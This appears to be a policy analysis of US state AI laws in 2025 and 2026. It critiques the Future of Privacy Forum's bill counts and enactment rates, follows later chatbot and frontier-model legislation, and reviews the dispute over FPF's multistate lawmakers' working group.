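The liability laws differ in whether they remove or add defences for companies. California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Texas's HB 149 adds a defence for companies that correct a violation and follow a recognised risk framework. Defences like those in Texas and Utah work as a kind of optional regulation, since companies don't have to adopt the safeguards but take a greater legal risk if they decline.

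Texas also gave its attorney general broad powers to investigate. The office can demand information about a company's data sources, model development and safeguards, even where the law does not otherwise require the company to document them. A cautious company would therefore probably keep such records.

Other measures, such as regulatory sandboxes, are meant to encourage development. In a sandbox, companies test new systems in a controlled setting under government supervision. Utah created one in 2024, and Texas and Delaware followed in 2025. Texas's programme runs for 36 months, and Delaware's is for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction.

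Montana's SB 212 goes further by creating a "right to compute". The state may restrict the use or development of AI only through narrowly tailored rules that serve a compelling government interest, a demanding test of the kind courts apply to limits on fundamental rights. The right is only statutory, so a later legislature can amend or repeal it. The law also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy, though a plan prepared under federal rules satisfies this requirement.

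None of the laws on FPF's 2025 list made AI developers generally liable for the harm their systems cause. New York's A 8833 would have held developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, but it did not become law.

### The forecasts for 2026

Gluck and colleagues expected legislators to return to chatbots and frontier models in 2026 and to keep struggling with definitions. They also saw AI agents and algorithmic pricing as emerging subjects.

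The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was clearly right about chatbots. It was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by March 2026, and in November it put the figure at nearly 126 in 37 states. In late August, FPF listed 11 new state laws, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California passed one in September and New York passed another in October, bringing the total to at least 13.

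These laws are harder to reconcile with the claim that states had moved towards transparency. California's SB 1119 limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the bill. According to WilmerHale, it also requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits and allows harmed children or their parents to sue. Six months earlier, FPF had observed that none of the year's bills would set session limits.

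New York's October law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. The attorney general can seek damages, the shutdown of a chatbot and the destruction of data, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The 2025 trend has thus partly continued. The IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found broad, cross-sector bills even rarer than before. Most new chatbot laws still include disclosure rules, but some of the most important now regulate how the product itself works.

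It is too early to judge whether any of this protects children. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September, but only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The other nine take effect in 2027.

The forecast about definitions was right for chatbots. The new laws differ both in which products they cover and in what they require. Georgia requires a companion chatbot to remind a 16-year-old every hour that it isn't human, while Idaho requires the reminder every three hours. Gluck and colleagues treated definitions mainly as a drafting problem, but McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to write chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. Frontier-model definitions, by contrast,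 became more alike once New York adopted California's threshold.

Interest in frontier models continued, as predicted, but few states acted on it. Illinois joined California and New York in having a law that covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

There has so far been much less legislation on AI agents than on chatbots. Gluck and colleagues suggested that ordinary risk assessments might not work well for agents, because an agent makes many linked decisions and the source of a harm is hard to trace. Alston & Bird (2026) did not include agents in its June list of the six main areas of AI regulation. General rules on chatbots or automated decisions may still cover some agents.

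That list included "surveillance pricing", which usually means using personal data to set a customer's price. In 2025 New York had already required sellers to disclose personalised algorithmic pricing, and California had amended its antitrust law to restrict some pricing algorithms. Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026) described "widespread scrutiny" of surveillance pricing in the first half of the year, which supports the forecast that the issue would grow.

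## What the bill counts measure, and how the reports were received

Gluck and colleagues base their account of 2025 on the 210 bills they tracked in 42 states and the 20 of these, about 9%, that they count as enacted. Their bill total is a fifth of what the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) reported for the same year, and their count of enacted bills was out of date within weeks. FPF publishes the lists behind its totals, so anyone can recount them, though the result often differs from the published figure.

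### Why FPF counted so few bills

NCSL, which serves all the state legislatures, counted 1,033 AI bills from every state, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C., according to Governing. FPF found eight states with no bill that could affect private companies, even indirectly. Gluck and colleagues left out criminal-law updates, bills that mentioned AI only in passing, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, public education and workforce training. They included rules for government agencies that were likely to bind the agencies' suppliers.

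The excluded subjects explain only part of the gap. About 340 bills, a third of NCSL's list, concern education, crime, elections, housing or child sexual abuse material, and removing them all would still leave about 700. Most of the remaining difference must come from the test of whether a bill affects companies.

Even by that test, FPF's list looks short. The supplement by Gluck and colleagues divides NCSL's bills into 295 that put obligations on industry and 685 that do not. (These add up to 980, so 53 bills are missing.) About 76% of FPF's 210 bills, or 160, put obligations on industry, little more than half of NCSL's 295. Some of the bills FPF left out probably fall under the subjects it excluded. FPF reasoned that housing bills, for example, were less likely to create duties for AI companies. But IAPP's *US State AI Legislation* (2025) describes a Maine bill to stop landlords from setting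 rents with AI, which would affect companies that sell rent-setting software.

FPF also applied its rule unevenly. The introduction to the October report says it leaves out bills establishing task forces, yet task forces make up 7.5% of the chart breaking down the 210 bills by subject.

Other trackers count different sets of bills. The IAPP tracks only bills that apply across sectors, so it leaves out bills on employment or on government's own AI. It also treats voluntary safeguards the same as mandatory ones, so a law that rewards companies for managing risk can look the same in its tracker as a law that requires them to. The Transparency Coalition (2025) tracked nearly 600 bills in 45 states and counted 73 laws by late October. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* has the widest count, with 1,208 bills and 144 laws.

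Deepfake laws account for much of the gap between MultiState's count of 144 laws and FPF's count of 20. States signed 68 deepfake laws in 2025, from 301 bills, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*. That is nearly half of MultiState's total, and FPF's exclusions remove most such laws. The difference in health laws is harder to explain, because MultiState counted nine, FPF lists five at most, and none of FPF's stated exclusions covers health. Laws on health insurers may explain the difference. The IAPP reported many bills to stop insurers from leaving claims decisions to AI, and none of FPF's 20 laws does this.

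MultiState is also the better guide to change over time, because it gives figures for two years. It counted 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, so bills nearly doubled in 2025 while laws rose by less than half. FPF's figures, about 112 bills in Rice's 2024 slides and 210 a year later, suggest similar growth in bills, but FPF does not say whether it used the same counting rule both times.

### How many bills became law

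When FPF listed 20 bills as "enacted" in October 2025, governors had signed 11 and had yet to decide on nine, eight of them in California. Six of the nine became law. The other three were California's AB 1064, SB 7 and SB 11. A California bill becomes law without the governor's signature unless he vetoes it, so he must have vetoed all three. That leaves 17 laws, or 8% of the 210 bills.

A larger problem with the published 9% is that its numerator and denominator cover different kinds of measures. The 20 laws exclude measures that deal only with government's own AI, but the 210 bills include many of them. Among only the bills with obligations on industry, 20 of about 160 passed, which is 12.5%, or about 11% after the vetoes. The October report also says that most of the enacted bills concerned government use or state investment, although its own definition excludes laws solely about government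 use.

The mismatch also explains why the report's success rates for its three private-sector categories (15%, 24% and 26%) are all well above the overall rate of 9%.

On the corrected basis, FPF's rate is close to the other trackers' rates. The Transparency Coalition's and MultiState's figures both give a rate of about 12%. The trackers' counts of AI bills differ widely, but in each count nearly nine in ten failed.

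The July preview used yet another counting rule. The Future of Privacy Forum put "22 Pieces of Enacted AI Legislation" in a heading, but the text and list below it have 16 enacted laws and two bills awaiting a governor's decision. That makes 18, and the preview does not account for the other four. Six of the 16 laws dealt with government's own AI, and the October report dropped them. The number of signed laws therefore fell from 16 to 11 between the two documents, although no state had repealed any.

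The table shows the count from July 2025 to February 2026. The figures come from recounting FPF's lists, and only some of them appear in FPF's text.

| Laws of 2025 on FPF's lists | Total | With Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| July preview, enacted | 16 | 11 |
| The same list without laws on government's own AI | 10 | 6 |
| October report, signed | 11 | 6 |
| October report, including bills awaiting governors | 20 | 6 |
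| The same list after the California vetoes | 17 | 6 |
| February 2026 chart, counting each state law separately | 20 | 8 |

The last total is also 20, but only by coincidence. In its chart, the Future of Privacy Forum added New Hampshire's chatbot law, Delaware's resolution on a sandbox for AI agents, and a Utah law that only postpones an earlier law's expiration, although the October report had expressly excluded laws that only change a date.

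### Laws that count more than once

Gluck and colleagues report nine enacted laws on particular uses of AI, ten on particular technologies and eight on liability. These add up to 27, although there were only 20 laws, because some laws are in more than one group. Utah's HB 452 is in all three, and five laws are in two: California's SB 53, AB 853 and AB 489, Montana's SB 212 and New York's RAISE Act.

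The overlap matters most for liability, which the October report presents as a newer approach, because liability provisions were more often part of other laws than laws of their own. Only two of the eight laws in the liability group, California's AB 316 and Texas's HB 149, appear in no other group. The other six are laws on subjects such as chatbots, frontier models and health that also include a defence, an enforcement power or a similar provision.

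The vetoes of SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064 also removed the small lead that technology-specific laws had over use-specific laws, leaving eight in each group. Technology-specific bills still passed at a higher rate, because legislators introduced fewer of them.

FPF's chart of all 210 bills by subject seems to count some of them twice as well. It lists finance at 0.4%, but one bill out of 210 would round to 0.5%, so the percentages must be based on a larger total.

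### Which party's bills passed

Democrats sponsored about 75% of the bills FPF tracked in 2025, but Republicans sponsored about 41% of those enacted. Republican bills therefore passed at roughly twice the rate of Democratic ones. The 41% includes laws on government's own use of AI, where Republicans were especially successful. Among the 20 laws that affect industry directly, the Republican share was 30%, and the vetoes raised it to 35%.

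The Republican share of enacted measures fell during the year mainly because of the legislative calendar. Earlier in the session, Republicans had sponsored close to 75% of enacted measures, since Texas, Utah, Montana and Arkansas had already passed their bills. California's legislature then sent its governor a large group of bills in September. All nine bills awaiting a governor in October had Democratic sponsors. The number of Republican laws affecting industry stayed at six throughout, so the change did not reflect a loss of interest among Republicans.

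Gluck and colleagues say that Republican bills often focus on liability protections and government use, while Democratic bills tend to favour transparency and consumer protection. Their tables support the point about government use, which was the subject of 43% of Republican bills and 27% of Democratic ones. The shares for liability are almost the same, at 15% and 14%. That category includes both bills that protect companies and bills that expose them to lawsuits, so it could hide a disagreement between the parties that the published percentages do not show.

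The tables also do not show why Republican bills did better. Part of the reason may be that industry opposes bills on government use less strongly, and a bill has a better chance of passing when its sponsor belongs to the majority party. Testing either explanation would require comparing bills on the same subject in legislatures controlled by different parties.

### The total for 2023 to 2025

The Future of Privacy Forum counts 27 enacted measures in 14 states over three years. This total is separate from the 27 category entries for 2025. The chart behind the total shows 15 states because it includes Delaware, whose entry is a joint resolution rather than a statute. Excluding that resolution and New York City's law leaves 25 state statutes from 14 states.

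The chart's detailed entries give yet another total, 30 state and local measures, because they list two Utah laws and one California law from 2025 separately. The overview at the front treats those three laws as updates to earlier acts.

The chart's starting year is also doubtful. The chart dates Minnesota's privacy act to 2023 but links to a law from the 2024 session. The only other entry for 2023 is New York City's law, which the city council passed in 2021 and the city began to enforce in July 2023. With Minnesota's date corrected, the chart contains no state law from 2023. States did legislate on AI that year. Connecticut passed SB 1103, for example, but that law covered the government's own use of AI.

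These errors are small, and none changes the overall finding that states introduced many AI bills and enacted few of them. They matter more to anyone who quotes a total without its definition, because FPF has published counts of 16, 20 and 22 for the AI laws enacted in a single year.

### The lawmakers' working group

FPF drew far more public attention for its work with legislators than for its surveys. It convened the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which by October 2024 had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). A steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency chose the topics. Maroney chaired it, and its members included the sponsors of the main bills on high-risk AI in Colorado, Virginia, Texas and New York.

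FPF handled administration and helped find speakers. Experts who wanted to present their work were to contact Rice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. Open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Participants were not to share details of the discussions, even with other FPF staff. FPF's corporate members could take part only if the steering committee invited them to speak on a topic.

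FPF said that the group did not aim to advance particular policies, though individual lawmakers might draft model bills. In an open letter that the IAPP published soon afterward, in December 2024, 62 members from 32 states said they were "working together on legislation for 2025" and would release draft models by early January. They wanted human oversight of important systems and a right for people to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them. They added that no model would imply other members' endorsement.

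### What the critics said

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the most detailed case against the group in *California Hold My Beer*, published in Hyperdimensional in late 2024. He pointed out that four members of the steering committee had written strikingly similar bills in Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and Texas within a year. He called FPF the leader of this effort and said a sophisticated policy organisation had drafted the core of the bills.

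Most of Ball's essay is about the draft Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. The bill would have made companies liable for any disparate impact of their AI on a protected group, and required them to repeat their impact assessments twice a year and after every update to the system. One clause would have banned any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without consent. Ball objected that every large language model can do this, so the clause could have outlawed ordinary chatbots. His objection is strong because the ban depended on what a system could do, not on how anyone used it.

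Ball's evidence that FPF wrote the bills is weaker. Similar texts from members of one committee show that the lawmakers coordinated or copied from each other, but they could have done so without FPF drafting anything. He found little public information about which outside organisations had taken part.

In February 2025 Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, repeated the charge in an opinion piece for Fox News (2025). He wrote that FPF was drafting state bills that mirrored President Biden's agenda, and noted its federal grants. He also argued that heavy rules would help large technology companies, which can afford to comply, at the expense of start-ups. He named no bill that FPF drafted and gave no evidence beyond the sponsors' connections with FPF.

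While free-market critics saw the bills as a burden on business, consumer groups thought they were too easy on it. These groups said the exemptions for decisions with "sufficient human review" would invite rubber-stamping and that the bills weakened people's right to sue, according to a news report excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. The report adds that Workday actively endorsed the group's efforts while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its hiring tool.

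### FPF's reply and withdrawal

On 24 January 2025 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, publicly asked Polonetsky about FPF's part in promoting the bills. Polonetsky called FPF a "neutral facilitator". On 25 February he announced that FPF would stop supporting the group, because misperceptions about it could affect how people saw FPF's wider work.

In the same statement, Polonetsky said lawmakers had set the agenda and FPF did not want to import European-style regulation. He also said FPF had played no role in the Texas bill and had no position on it. The bill's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank.

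Senator Ted Cruz's staff said the opposite in April, calling FPF "a key player in the creation" of the Texas bill in the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. Neither the press release nor the committee's accompanying letter cites a document showing this. The letter lists measures from Virginia, Texas and Colorado as state AI "laws developed with FPF's assistance", but only Colorado's was a law. Virginia's governor had vetoed his state's bill, and Capriglione had replaced the original Texas bill in March with a much narrower version.

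Cruz had better evidence for a smaller charge. After President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, FPF retitled a February 2024 press release that had presented its grants as advancing that order. An archived copy still has the old title. The change gives some reason to doubt FPF's promise to be "fully transparent", but it is not evidence of who wrote the state bills.

Neither side's account fits the public record well. FPF gave the sponsors of similar bills a place to meet and helped choose the experts they heard, which is a form of influence even if FPF never drafted any bill text. But the group's members did not all want the same laws. Signatories of the open letter sponsored six of the 20 measures that FPF later counted as enacted in 2025, including Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits the state's power to regulate AI.

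### Criticism and use of the reports themselves

Hardly any of this criticism was about the surveys. Cruz's letter cites other work by Rice, but not the 2024 report, published seven months earlier. Ball and Lonsdale do not discuss it either. Little criticism of FPF's categories or counts has been published, but that is weak evidence that they are sound.

The controversy raises a fair question about independence. Maroney, who chaired the working group, was one of the outside readers of the 2024 report, and two others came from Workday, which had endorsed the group's efforts. The October 2025 report names no outside readers. It discusses bills by Maroney, Capriglione and Virginia's Michelle Maldonado without mentioning that FPF had convened a group with all three on its steering committee. A sentence disclosing this would have helped readers judge the analysis.

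However, there is little sign that the connection biased the findings. The main conclusion for 2025 was that no state had followed Colorado in passing a similarly broad law, and an organisation campaigning for such laws would have had little reason to emphasise that.

There is also little evidence of how people used the reports. The Colorado legislature's website hosts an FPF policy brief on the state's 2024 AI Act, which suggests that FPF's explanations reached the people writing the laws, but the brief is separate from the surveys. Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* cites FPF's report on state legislation and argues that federal law should override the states' rules.
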